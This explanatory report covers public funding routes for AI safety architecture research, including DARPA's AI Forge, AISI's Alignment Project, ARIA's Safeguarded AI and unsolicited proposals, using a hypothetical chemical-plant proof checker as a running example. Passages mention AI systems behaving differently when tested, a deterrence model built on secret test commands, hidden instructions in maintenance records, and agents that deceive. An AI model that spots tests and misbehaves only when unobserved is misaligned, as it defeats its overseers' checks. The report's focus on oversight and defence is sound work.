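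In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first round then capped projects at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. If a university adds 50 per cent to direct costs for overhead, that leaves $1 million for the research itself. The cap excludes computing, which teams estimate separately and which has no fixed limit. A CLARA team's $2 million has to cover computing and two years of work, so an AI Forge team may have more to spend per month despite the lower cap.

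### The first round

Universities showed a lot of interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request, and by late August 129 institutions were participating in the forum. Competition could be stiff because DARPA expected to make only "several" awards a year. For example, if 60 universities entered a round and five won, one in twelve would succeed.

The first round has closed, but as of early December 2026 there seemed to be no public list of its winners. In late August GovSignals listed no active projects and no published results. A twelve-month project that began after that can't finish before late August 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge the programme by its results.

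The date of the next round was also unclear to outsiders. In late November the forum's public home page still listed 23 October as the release date for the next schedule. Members may already have had the schedule, because GovSignals planned to publish it on the portal they use.

### Frontier models, and the companies that supply them

Access to frontier models would let universities study failures that smaller models may not show, such as behaving differently during a test. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, and companies have little commercial reason to do the research. Under AI Forge, a team can request computing resources and credits for companies' models.

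Credits normally let researchers send requests to a model without seeing or changing its weights. That is enough to test a proof checker or a filter that works outside the model, but it wouldn't help much with Scientist AI, whose safety is supposed to come from training a different kind of model from the beginning. A twelve-month project is also probably too short to train one.

The companies that supply the models also helped define the problems, and some new architectures could replace the methods those companies sell. Every abstract must address a challenge on the list, so a rival approach could be kept out if nobody at the workshop suggested a challenge it would fit, even if no company argued against it. Universities could not easily have added the missing challenge, as DARPA's descriptions of the workshop mention companies and government officials but no university researchers.

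The companies also have a continuing role as the forum's scientific advisory board. Marge lists project selection and the choice of challenges among the contributions to the forum, apparently as part of the board's work. The governing council, led by government agencies, makes the final decisions. But advisers can influence those decisions without a vote, particularly on technical subjects they know better than the officials do.

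DARPA told universities in June that company representatives might read their responses. The risk was fairly low, because the responses described staff, facilities and interests, and DARPA warned universities to leave out confidential material they had no authority to share. Letting companies read the abstracts would be riskier, because a good abstract explains a new idea before its inventors have the money to develop it.

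DARPA says one benefit for companies is the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their engineers know a great deal about how these systems fail, so it would be a mistake to design the checks without them. But the companies would also have an interest in checks that their own products can pass.

However, the first fifteen challenges don't look like an attempt to protect those products. In one, DARPA calls for work that goes beyond "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails", which implies criticism of the companies' current safeguards. Another challenge is to find the cause of an AI system's failure without access to the model's internals. A good solution would help a customer trace a fault to a company's model without relying on the company's account.

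A bigger concern is that most of the challenges seek ways to understand, steer or defend the kinds of models and agents that companies already build, and few leave much room to ask whether a different kind of system would be safer. DARPA also hopes to make these research directions attractive enough for frontier companies to invest in. A reviewer with that aim has some reason to prefer a component that fits existing models over an architecture that would make them obsolete.

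Such assumptions could come from the armed forces as well as the companies. DARPA takes the position, in a challenge about systems that keep learning while in use, that the benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who thinks these systems are too dangerous to deploy would have trouble writing an abstract for it. But the armed forces have their own reason to want AI that adapts quickly to an enemy's tactics, so DARPA might have set the same challenge if no company had attended.

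The access is probably worth the risk of some company influence for a team whose architecture works with existing models. A team that wants to replace those models has less to gain, and DARPA's office-wide call may suit it better because it doesn't tie proposals to a list that companies helped to write.

DARPA could reduce the suspicion by publishing the problems that participants suggested and the workshop rejected. It could also keep company advisers away from proposals that compete with their employers' products, as it excludes people with a financial interest from its ordinary reviews. The list of winners will also provide some evidence, but it will be hard to interpret without knowing what the losing teams proposed. If every winner adds something to an existing model, the council may have rejected more radical designs, or the universities may not have submitted any.

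## How Britain's science department funds alignment research

LawZero could not have entered AI Forge on its own, but it has won a British public grant for work on Scientist AI from the Alignment Project. This AISI fund, which opened in July 2025, supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. DSIT also sponsors an independent funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build something much like the chemical plant's proof checker, but has since changed direction.

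### What the Alignment Project pays for

According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or to design systems that don't attempt them. The plant's proof checker fits the first aim, and Scientist AI fits the second.

AISI publishes a list of research questions for each academic subject, but applicants can propose something else. It has no preference between theory and experiment. An unusual architecture is therefore more likely to qualify for this fund than for AI Forge or CLARA, which have narrower requirements.

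Grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million, and can come with cloud computing and advice from AISI's researchers. Some of the fund's private backers may invest in a company in return for shares instead. AISI expects most projects to last 6 to 24 months, according to its *How to apply*. It recommended only four to six months for projects it paid for directly, which might be long enough to test a proof checker on one simulated plant.

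The fund was large for its field even at its launch, when it had £15 million, or about $20 million. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the field, had paid for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer.)

### How AISI chooses projects

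Applicants start with a short form. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets limits of 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also list their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. Someone with a hundred-page design has to pick the part that most needs research and explain it in 500 words.

AISI first checks that the applicant's organisation is eligible, legally registered and financially sound, and looks for signs of fraud. An application that fails these checks goes no further. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, then judge the remaining forms against five criteria:

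| Criterion | What the applicant has to show | How a proposal for a proof checker could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The research addresses a clearly defined alignment problem | It deals only with faulty pumps and never considers a misbehaving AI |
| Feasibility | The aims and methods suit the time and budget, and there is a plan for the main risks | It promises a complete mathematical model of a refinery in six months |
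| Innovation | The approach is original and more than an incremental improvement | It makes an existing checker 10 per cent faster |
| Actionability | The results will be tangible, and somebody will be able to use them | It ends with a theorem and no idea of who might apply it |
| Capacity | The team has the skills and record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable | Nobody on the team has ever verified software |

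A proposal must pass all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so a strong idea can't make up for an unworkable plan. AISI doesn't score or weight the criteria and says it judges the short forms holistically, though other funders in the coalition may add their own scores. Under DARPA's Disruptioneering rules, by contrast, a proposal can succeed if its strengths outweigh its weaknesses.

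Each shortlisted team works with a research sponsor for three or four weeks. The sponsor suggests improvements to the method, the budget and the plan for handling risks, and the team then submits a full application. A separate panel assesses it, and a selection board makes the final decision. The sponsor can't join the panel, because AISI wants to avoid "advocacy bias" from someone who helped write the proposal.

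Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback. A team rejected at the first stage isn't told which criterion it failed, so it can't tell whether reviewers found a flaw in the architecture or just thought the budget was too high. It may submit a revised proposal in a later round, but AISI rejects exact copies. DARPA gives applicants more help, because its guide requires programme managers to give reasons when they discourage an abstract.

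### The first round

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the total was exactly 800, the success rates were:

- reaching the shortlist: 101/800 ≈ 12.6 per cent
- winning a grant after reaching the shortlist: 60/101 ≈ 59 per cent
- winning a grant overall: 60/800 = 7.5 per cent

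The real total was slightly higher, so the overall rate was a little below 7.5 per cent. About 94 per cent of the rejections came at the first stage. AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline, and 800 forms of 1,200 words each would contain nearly a million words. In that time, reviewers could judge whether an idea looked promising, but they couldn't have checked a complicated design.

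By February 2026, the fund had about £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. An equal split would give each project £450,000, but the average cash grant may be smaller because some of the support is computing. Amazon's cloud business contributed £5 million in credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

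AISI normally pays each month for work already done, once the team has reported on its milestones. A small organisation therefore needs enough money to cover the first month's wages, although AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. At the end of the project, the team submits a report, and AISI staff check whether the team achieved what it agreed to do.

The team owns any intellectual property it creates, but it must give the fund a free worldwide licence, which the fund can pass on to others. An inventor who hopes to sell the architecture should ask whether the AI companies that back the fund could receive such a licence.

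In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said that the fund's second round would open in summer 2026, but it apparently didn't. By August, AISI had put a notice on the fund's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason in the notice. It expects to run other academic grant programmes, but an inventor with a new architecture can't currently apply to this fund.

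### Three of the funded designs

LawZero's grant funds two parts of Scientist AI. One is the system that labels its training data, separating facts from opinions. The other is a pair of components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

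The labelling work is badly needed because it still had no finished algorithm in July 2026, five months after AISI announced the grant. A good test would be to give the labeller 5,000 statements that experts have already classified and count how often it treats an opinion as a fact.

Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around an AI system. Part of their project concerns memory, since designers can make an AI system forget things on purpose, which they can't do with a person. Suppose the chemical plant's operators erase the language model's memory after every command, and one command in ten is a test that isn't connected to the real valves. If the model can't recognise the tests, it has to behave the same way in both situations. Let G be what it gains by misbehaving on a real command and L what it loses if the operators catch it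 in a test. Its expected gain from misbehaving is:

0.9G − 0.1L

This is negative if L is more than nine times G, so a large enough penalty would make misbehaviour not worth the risk. The operators could use a smaller penalty if they ran more tests. The method assumes that the model responds to incentives and has no other way to spot a test, and both assumptions would need evidence.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the training process, in which a procedure called an optimiser adjusts a model's internal numbers. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to calculate how likely training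 is to produce a dangerous one. The safety argument for Scientist AI requires such an estimate.

The grant announcement gives no numerical target for any of these teams. The Stanford project has the clearest questions: whether the method works at a meaningful scale, whether changing one part of the model speeds up training, and whether developers can steer training towards safer solutions. A clear negative answer to any of them would be useful. LawZero's published aims are to improve how models judge information and to make their reasoning easier to inspect, and it could make some progress on both without showing that Scientist AI is safe. The funding agreements may contain stricter milestones, but outsiders need to see them and the final reports to know whether a project succeeded.

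### The earlier systemic safety grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded projects to protect society from the effects of AI, including failures in financial markets, health care and energy grids. The scheme reportedly received over 300 applications, which more than 150 external reviewers helped to assess. AISI shortlisted 82 of them. It awarded 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

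On those figures, just under 7 per cent of applicants won a grant, close to the rate for the later Alignment Project. But only 24 per cent of shortlisted teams succeeded, compared with 59 per cent in the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project rejected more people early, which spared them a full application, but it judged them on less information.

The large group of external reviewers was probably better for unusual ideas. If two people read each application, each reviewer had only about four. In the Alignment Project, AISI's own researchers judged the short forms before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. AISI's researchers know the field well, but colleagues may share opinions about which designs are worth pursuing, and they could reject an unfamiliar architecture before anyone outside the institute saw it.

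The Alignment Project's system of research sponsors came from another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. The fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, according to AISI's *Grants*. Sponsors can help a newcomer turn a good idea into a workable project, but only if the idea passes the first stage.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. These companies would benefit if the fund favoured research that improved their existing products over research that could replace those products. A team might also hesitate to publish results that embarrass a company that funds it. AISI needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, which gives it another reason not to offend them.

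OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only pays for more proposals that have already passed review. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps to administer the grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the time its researchers judge the short forms, and its final panel is independent of the research sponsors. The rule about sponsors stops AISI staff from favouring projects they have worked on, but it doesn't limit what a company can do.

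AISI's guidance also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore refuse to fund a rival design, though it might be unable to stop another funder from supporting it. Funders other than AISI may set their own grant terms, and AISI decides questions about publication case by case. Before signing, a team should find out who is funding the grant and whether that funder can delay or prevent publication.

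The research side also has a possible conflict of interest. Bengio, LawZero's founder, sits on the fund's seven-member advisory board. Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's backers, said the board would guide the project's "strategy and vision", and it has also supported Bengio's research. Guiding strategy is different from choosing grants, and there is no sign that Bengio judged LawZero's application. A public record of who recused themselves from each decision would remove the doubt, and it could also name each project's funder.

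The grant to LawZero is weak evidence that the companies haven't kept out rival designs. Bengio proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents they are building, but LawZero's immediate aim is to make a guardrail for other companies' models, which the backers might want.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA takes larger risks than most public funders and, like DARPA, gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. It has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The first director was David Dalrymple, who was also lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since replaced him, and he is now its technical adviser.

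Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes two original aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes to do. The programme had three parts, and ARIA has changed all of them:

| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
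|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A shared language and platform for describing systems, stating safety rules and checking proofs | Larger, with an extra £18 million and a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | AI that helps experts to model complex systems, and autonomous systems that people can verify | Cancelled before ARIA chose a team for the main award |
| Applications | Guaranteed safe AI in areas such as energy and supply chains | Early projects continued, but new funding is for cybersecurity |

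Much of the tooling money supports mathematics that a safety architecture could use. For example, ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, which can limit the chance that a system ever reaches a dangerous state. In a simple version, engineers look for a formula that gives every state of the chemical plant a danger score. No score is below zero, and any state in which the tank has burst scores at least 1. The engineers then prove that, from any state short of a burst, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score. It follows that:

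chance that the tank ever bursts ≤ the plant's starting score

To see why, suppose the tank bursts in 1 per cent of runs. Those runs end with a score of at least 1, so they alone bring the average over all runs to at least 0.01. Since the average can't rise, the starting score must also have been at least 0.01. If the description of the plant is correct, a plant that starts with a score of 0.0001 therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting its tank, however long it runs.

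Finding a suitable formula is hard, so Ammann, like Dalrymple, wants AI to search for one. Ammann also wants the tools to record the formula alongside the description of the plant, so that engineers can see which guarantees to recheck when the description changes.

### How ARIA chose projects and changed course

ARIA published a separate call for each part of the programme. For the applications part, it planned to pay teams first to learn what customers needed and then to build systems, according to a 2024 notice on the government website Find a Tender. One early team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the chains mathematically and looked for the most promising uses of AI.

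For its machine learning competition, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for an £18 million award. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications for the main award closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills without a special research team. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

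By stopping early, ARIA avoided spending £18 million on skills that companies were likely to develop anyway. The decision was hard on applicants, who had nearly finished their proposals and lost the chance to compete for reasons unrelated to the quality of their designs.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems, such as energy grids. The original plan assumed that developers might not release the most dangerous AI openly, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events proved this wrong. The assumption matters because a gatekeeper cannot protect the public if a powerful model is openly available and attackers can use it directly. Ammann adds that an international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely.

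These are reasons to doubt that gatekeepers can protect society from AI in general, but a gatekeeper might still be able to protect a chemical plant. The plant's owner can make sure every command passes through the proof checker, whatever models other people use. ARIA changed its plans before anyone had tested that kind of design at full scale, so its decision shouldn't count as a failed test.

### The cybersecurity call

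ARIA's newest call offers £20 million to test how far AI can help people write software with mathematical proofs of its security, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. Teams of builders, known as blue teams, can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, so the call would fund five to eight of them if they received all the money. ARIA accepts proposals continuously and reviews them every quarter, although Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gave 31 October 2026 as a cut-off.

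The call covers important pieces of software, so the chemical plant's engineers probably couldn't get funding for their whole architecture. They might qualify with a small program that passes approved commands to the valves and blocks everything else. Dalrymple had suggested a similar first project, a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led the DARPA programme that protected a helicopter's flight controls with verified software.

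A red team will use AI tools to attack what the blue teams build, in a series of eight-week sprints. The blue teams must state in advance which attacks their proofs cover and what they have assumed. If the red team breaks in, the engineers can find out whether the proof was wrong, an assumption was false, or the attack was one the blue teams hadn't claimed to stop. That would be much better evidence about a design than a final report from its inventors.

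## Routes for people and small firms without a sponsor

ARIA's cybersecurity call suits teams that can take on a project worth millions of pounds. Often, no current call fits a smaller team's design. In the United States, smaller teams can still send an agency an unsolicited proposal, compete for a small-business award or offer to do joint research with NIST. Britain has fewer routes for unsolicited ideas, and several require a university or another research body as a partner.

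Suppose three engineers designed the chemical plant's proof checker. They have a prototype that controls a simulated plant with six valves and enough savings for about a year, but none of them works at a university. They want an expert's opinion of the design and money to test it on a simulated plant with 200 valves.

### Unsolicited proposals in the United States

An unsolicited proposal is an offer to do research for an agency that hasn't asked for it. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.6* (2026), a valid proposal has to pass six tests:

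1. It is innovative and unique.
2. The proposer thought of it and developed it independently.
3. The government did not supervise, endorse or direct its preparation.
4. It has enough detail for officials to judge whether the work deserves support and could help the agency's mission.
5. It is not an early bid for something the agency is known to need and could buy through a competition.
6. It does not address a requirement that the agency has already published.

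The proposer must also intend to do the work. Under the regulation, an idea that somebody offers the government without planning to develop it further is a "contribution", not an unsolicited proposal. Someone who sends in a finished design and asks only for an assessment therefore has no right to a reply under these rules. The engineers would have to offer a project with a price, a timetable and named staff, such as eight months' work on the 200-valve test for $240,000.

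Each agency must have a contact point for these proposals. The contact point checks that a proposal is valid, relates to the agency's mission, has overall merit and includes enough technical and cost information. If the proposal passes, the contact point must promptly acknowledge it and send it on for evaluation. If it fails, the contact point must promptly give the proposer the reasons in writing. The regulation does not define "promptly". The reasons may have nothing to do with the architecture; for example, the contact point can reject a proposal because it fits one of the agency's open calls.

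Evaluators then consider the proposal's originality and merit, its value to the agency, the team's abilities and whether the cost is realistic. Even a favourable evaluation doesn't guarantee a contract. Agencies normally have to let companies compete for contracts, so officials must justify buying from a single source. A technical office must also provide the money, and the contracting officer must follow the rules on public notice.

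These rules are changing. Most agencies now use a rewritten version of the regulation under temporary permissions called class deviations. The rewrite streamlines the text and moves unsolicited proposals to Subpart 15.5 (Koses, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*). NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, adopted the rewritten part from 15 January 2026 and kept the statutory requirements on unsolicited proposals (Bradley, 2025, *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*). In September 2026 the council in charge of the regulation proposed permanent rules and took comments until 19 October, but it gave no date for a final version (the law firm Wiley, 2026, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). The engineers should ask the contact point which text applies, because details such as the duty to give reasons could differ.

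### How DARPA and NIST treat them

DARPA's *Contracts Management* states, "We do not encourage submission of unsolicited proposals." People who find no suitable call can use a contact form to ask DARPA's contracts office whether a proposal would be appropriate. Few AI designs are likely to need this route, because DARPA's office-wide calls are broad enough that a design with a military use will usually fit one. Mississippi State University's *Submitting Unsolicited Proposals* advises researchers to look for an active call first, find the right technical contact and send a short paper if the call allows it.

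An office-wide call is also less work for a small team. DARPA has described three ways to respond: an executive summary of about two pages, an abstract of up to five pages, or a full proposal. Some ideas become "seedlings", which DARPA uses to find out whether "disbelief" in an idea can turn into "mere doubt". The 200-valve test would make a reasonable seedling, since nobody knows whether the language model could find proofs fast enough.

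The engineers have just missed the most obvious call, from DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which covers software. The office took abstracts until 1 November 2026 and full proposals, by invitation only, until 30 November, according to DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement HR001126S0001* (2025). DARPA usually renews these calls every year, so the engineers could wait for the next one or send a summary to the Defense Sciences Office, whose call is still open.

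Applicants new to defence work may not have to share a project's cost. In an earlier call, DARPA expected some companies to pay a third, but not those with less than $50 million in defence contracts over the previous year.

NIST's small-business programme does not accept unsolicited proposals, so applicants must choose a topic from its annual notice. NIST also tells applicants not to cite it in support of an application because it cannot endorse private entities, which means a supportive email from a NIST scientist won't help as a reference.

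The small-business rule doesn't cover ordinary contracts, so the engineers could still send NIST an unsolicited proposal under the Commerce Department's version of the regulation. They would do better to propose something close to NIST's own measurement work, such as a set of simulated plants on which anyone could compare proof checkers with other safeguards.

Holland & Knight's *Unsolicited Proposals* calls this route "low-risk and high-reward", though it says companies don't use it often. The law firm advises companies on such proposals, so it has an interest in making them sound attractive. It also says that a company can send the same proposal to several agencies (the regulation calls for proposers to name the others) and that the only real cost is the time spent writing. That cost matters to three people living on savings. If a proposal takes six weeks of one engineer's time at $3,000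 a week, it costs them $18,000.

### Small-business research awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme reserves part of federal research spending for small American companies. A company must generally be for-profit, have no more than 500 employees and be mostly owned by US citizens or permanent residents. Phase I pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for development. Some agencies let a company go directly to Phase II if it has already shown that its idea is feasible. The government takes no shares in the company.

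Each award is for a topic that an agency has written, and the topics can be very specific. DARPA published one called "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems" on 2 September 2026 and accepted proposals from 23 September to 21 October. It offered $300,000 for a twelve-month Phase I or $1.8 million for two years of Phase II work, according to *DARPA's Biggest Single-Tranche AI Award This Cycle* (2026) by Granted, which sells grant-writing software.

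DARPA wants a simulated market in which AI agents bid against each other while receiving information from a news feed. Researchers would infer an AI system's preferences from how it acts when it has something to gain, without listing harmful traits in advance. They would be allowed to use only the system's answers, so the method would also work on a foreign model whose internal workings nobody in the United States can inspect.

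By the ninth month of Phase I, agents based on at least ten language models must be trading. By the twelfth, the market must reach more than 90 per cent allocative efficiency, a measure of how far goods go to the buyers who value them most. For example, two identical items are for sale, and three buyers each want one, valuing it at $10, $8 and $5. The total value is highest, at $18, if the first two buyers get the items. If the $10 and $5 buyers get them instead, the total is $15 and the efficiency is 15/18, or 83 per cent, which would fail. The target matters because strange bids in a badly designed market might come from the rules rather than the AI.

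In Phase II, the researchers would add agents that imitate human traders, and would study how AI agents collaborate and deceive. At least one agent should represent the AI system's user, so the researchers can explore whether the system might encourage delusions or erode military discipline.

The proof checker would not have qualified, because it blocks an AI system's actions and DARPA was buying a way to measure a system's influence. The engineers could have applied with a different project, but Granted thinks a strong team would need an economist who knows how people behave in auctions. That project would also have taken them away from their own design for up to two years. They would do better to register as a government supplier now and wait for a topic on verification or control, because four weeks is a short time to do the paperwork and write a proposal.

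They should also check what code they would have to hand over. This topic requires Phase II teams to deliver their source code by month 21. If the company marks the code correctly, the programme's rules normally restrict the government's right to share it for twenty years.

### Joint research with NIST

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside organisation work on a project together. NIST can contribute staff, equipment and laboratory space, but it cannot legally give its partner money under the agreement. The partner provides its own staff and may have to pay some of NIST's costs. If a firm with three engineers assigned one of them to the project half-time for a year, it would use a sixth of its engineering time without earning anything from the work.

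The agreement typically lets each side own what its own staff invent, gives the government a free licence to use the partner's inventions, and lets the partner negotiate a licence to NIST's. The two sides can agree to keep results confidential for up to five years. To start, the engineers would need to find a NIST scientist who wants to work on the problem, and then lawyers would have to agree the terms.

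NIST's AI consortium uses this type of agreement with many organisations at once. It started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including large AI companies, universities and small firms. NIST asked members to contribute expertise, products, data or models. Some NIST consortia charge an annual fee, so the engineers should ask whether this one does, and whether it is admitting new members, before they prepare an application.

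As members, they could meet the people who write NIST's guidance and companies that might try the checker. Membership would not mean that NIST had reviewed or approved the checker.

### What Britain accepts outside open calls

Neither DSIT nor AISI appears to have an equivalent of the American rule on unsolicited proposals, which requires written reasons. Anyone can write to them, but a letter to DSIT will probably go to staff who explain government policy and do not assess designs. An email to an AISI researcher who works on AI control is more likely to get a technical reply, though the researcher has no obligation to send one.

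AISI's Challenge Fund is the closest thing to a standing offer. It accepts proposals on topics outside AISI's own list, but only from academic institutions and non-profit organisations. An applicant could have an answer within about ten weeks: two to four for AISI to consider the first form, typically two for a shortlisted team to improve its full application with a member of staff, and up to four for a decision. The latest event on the fund's web page is a webinar in June 2025, so the engineers would need to ask whether the fund is still open. They could set up a non-profit to apply, but a new one with no accounts might struggle to show that it can manage a grant.

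The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a funding body within UK Research and Innovation, has long accepted proposals at any time on any subject in its field, which includes computing. The applicant must work at an eligible institution, usually a university. Other academics review the proposal, and the applicant can normally see their comments and reply. Few other routes give a proposer detailed written criticism from experts, so the engineers would do well to find an academic to lead the application.

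Innovate UK, another part of the same organisation, funds companies, mainly through competitions with set subjects and deadlines. It usually pays a small company up to 70 per cent of a research project's cost. On a £200,000 project, the engineers would have to find at least £60,000 themselves.

### The engineers' options

The table assumes that the engineers have a company in the country where they apply. The costs and waiting times are rough estimates where an organisation publishes no figure.

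| Route | Can they use it? | Cost of trying | Wait | Who reads it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA office-wide call | Yes | Two or three days for a summary | About 30 days for a first answer | DARPA technical staff | Encouragement or discouragement, and later perhaps an award |
| US unsolicited proposal | Yes, if no open call fits | About six weeks of one person's time | Weeks for a first answer, months for an evaluation | The agency's contact point, then its experts | Written reasons for rejection, or an evaluation and perhaps a contract |
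| US small-business award | Yes, if Americans own most of the company and a topic fits | Four to eight weeks of one person's time | Several months | Government technical staff | An award or a refusal |
| Joint research with NIST | Yes, if a NIST scientist is interested | Unpaid work, legal advice and possibly a share of NIST's costs | Several months | The scientist and NIST's lawyers | Shared results but no money |
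| NIST AI consortium | Perhaps, if NIST is admitting members | Unpaid work and possibly a fee | Unknown | NIST staff | Contacts and a chance to contribute |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Only through a university or non-profit, if it is open | One to three weeks of one person's time | Up to about ten weeks | AISI researchers | £50,000 to £200,000, or a refusal |
| UK research council grant | Only through an eligible institution | About two months of one person's time | Six months or more | Academics | Expert comments, and a grant or a refusal |
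| Innovate UK competition | Yes, if the subject fits | Three or four weeks of one person's time, plus at least 30 per cent of the project's cost | Several months | Outside assessors | Comments, and a part-grant or a refusal |
| Letter to DSIT or AISI | Yes | An afternoon | Unknown | Correspondence staff or a researcher | Perhaps a reply |

The engineers can save time by writing five two-page summaries first, then one full proposal to the most interested agency. At half a week per summary and six weeks per proposal, this would take eight and a half weeks, compared with 30 weeks for five full proposals.

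In the United States, people and small firms without a sponsor could start by sending DARPA a summary and look for a NIST scientist while they wait. In Britain, their best first step is to find a university partner, which could let them apply to both the Challenge Fund and the research council. An academic partner would help in the United States too. Many National Science Foundation programmes accept proposals without a specific call, according to Mississippi State University, and AI Forge admits outsiders only as part of a university's team.

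### Preparing a submission that a stranger can check

A reviewer who has never heard of the engineers can't rely on their reputation, so their submission has to make the evidence easy to check. It needs to cover five things.

It should start with the threat. The engineers might write that the checker is meant to stop a language model from raising a tank's pressure above its limit, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in the maintenance records. They should add that it doesn't protect against a corroded pipe or an operator who switches the checker off. Otherwise, a reviewer has to guess which attacks the checker is meant to stop.

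The engineers then need a claim that a test could prove wrong. They could state that, in the published simulator, the checker never accepts an action that takes the pressure above 8 bar, and that the system can still finish at least 60 per cent of its tasks. One accepted action that breaks the limit would refute the claim.

The submission also needs a baseline, meaning the best simple alternative. A list of forbidden commands is much easier to build than a proof checker, so a reviewer will want to know whether the proofs add anything. Suppose the engineers run the same 1,000 scenarios three ways:

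| System | Runs above the pressure limit | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 90 | 96 per cent |
| Model with a list of forbidden commands | 12 | 91 per cent |
| Model with the proof checker | 0 | 62 per cent |

If the checker had the same failure rate as the list, 1.2 per cent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent runs would be 0.988^1000, or about 6 in a million, so the checker is almost certainly safer than the list in this simulator. But most of the improvement over the model alone came from the list, and the checker reduced finished work by another 29 percentage points. A plant's owner might reasonably choose either. Without the middle row, the checker would have looked far more impressive than it is.

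The fourth requirement is code that runs. A reviewer should be able to repeat the main result with one command on an ordinary rented computer, using the exact version of the model that the engineers used. The instructions should state how long this takes and how much it costs. A reviewer with an hour to spare can try a test that takes twenty minutes and costs $15, but probably won't try one that needs a week of setup.

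Finally, somebody with no stake in the design should have reproduced the result, and it helps if that person also writes new scenarios. Suppose an outside engineer adds 500 scenarios and the pressure exceeds the limit in two of them, because the simulator did not allow for valves sticking. The team should report this, correct the description of the plant and run everything again. A reviewer will have more confidence in a design if an outsider has looked for its faults than if it has only passed all of its inventors' tests.

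### Confidentiality and patents

An unsolicited proposal can stay confidential if the submitter marks the title page and each restricted page with the exact wording the regulation provides for them. If the wording differs, the agency must return the proposal, but the submitter can correct it and send it again. Officials need the submitter's agreement before they use the idea in a call for proposals or in negotiations with a competitor, and written permission before they show the proposal to experts outside the government.

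That protection doesn't cover information that the government can get from another source without restriction. The markings also don't override the Freedom of Information Act, so the engineers should identify their trade secrets clearly. DSIT has to answer information requests under Britain's own law, which has exemptions for trade secrets and for material supplied in confidence.

Confidentiality conflicts with the advice to share code and have others reproduce the results. One solution is to apply for a patent first. In the United States, inventors generally have a year after publishing to file. Britain and most of Europe have no such general grace period, so the engineers should file before they publish if they may want a patent there. They may not get one, because the United States and Britain both restrict patents on software and mathematical methods. A lawyer's fees could also use up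 several months of their savings.

A patent wouldn't show that the design is safe, because examiners mainly assess whether an invention is new and not obvious, and they don't test the checker against attacks. If the engineers care more about earning trust in the design than about selling it, publishing the code is probably the better choice.

### Who gets read when anyone can write a proposal

A well-written forty-page proposal no longer shows that somebody spent weeks on an idea, because AI tools can produce one in minutes, with equations, references and a confident account of results that may not exist. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after some had sent large numbers that AI tools may have helped to write. One had sent more than 40 in a single round. DARPA's Defense Sciences Office allows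 each lead researcher one pending submission.

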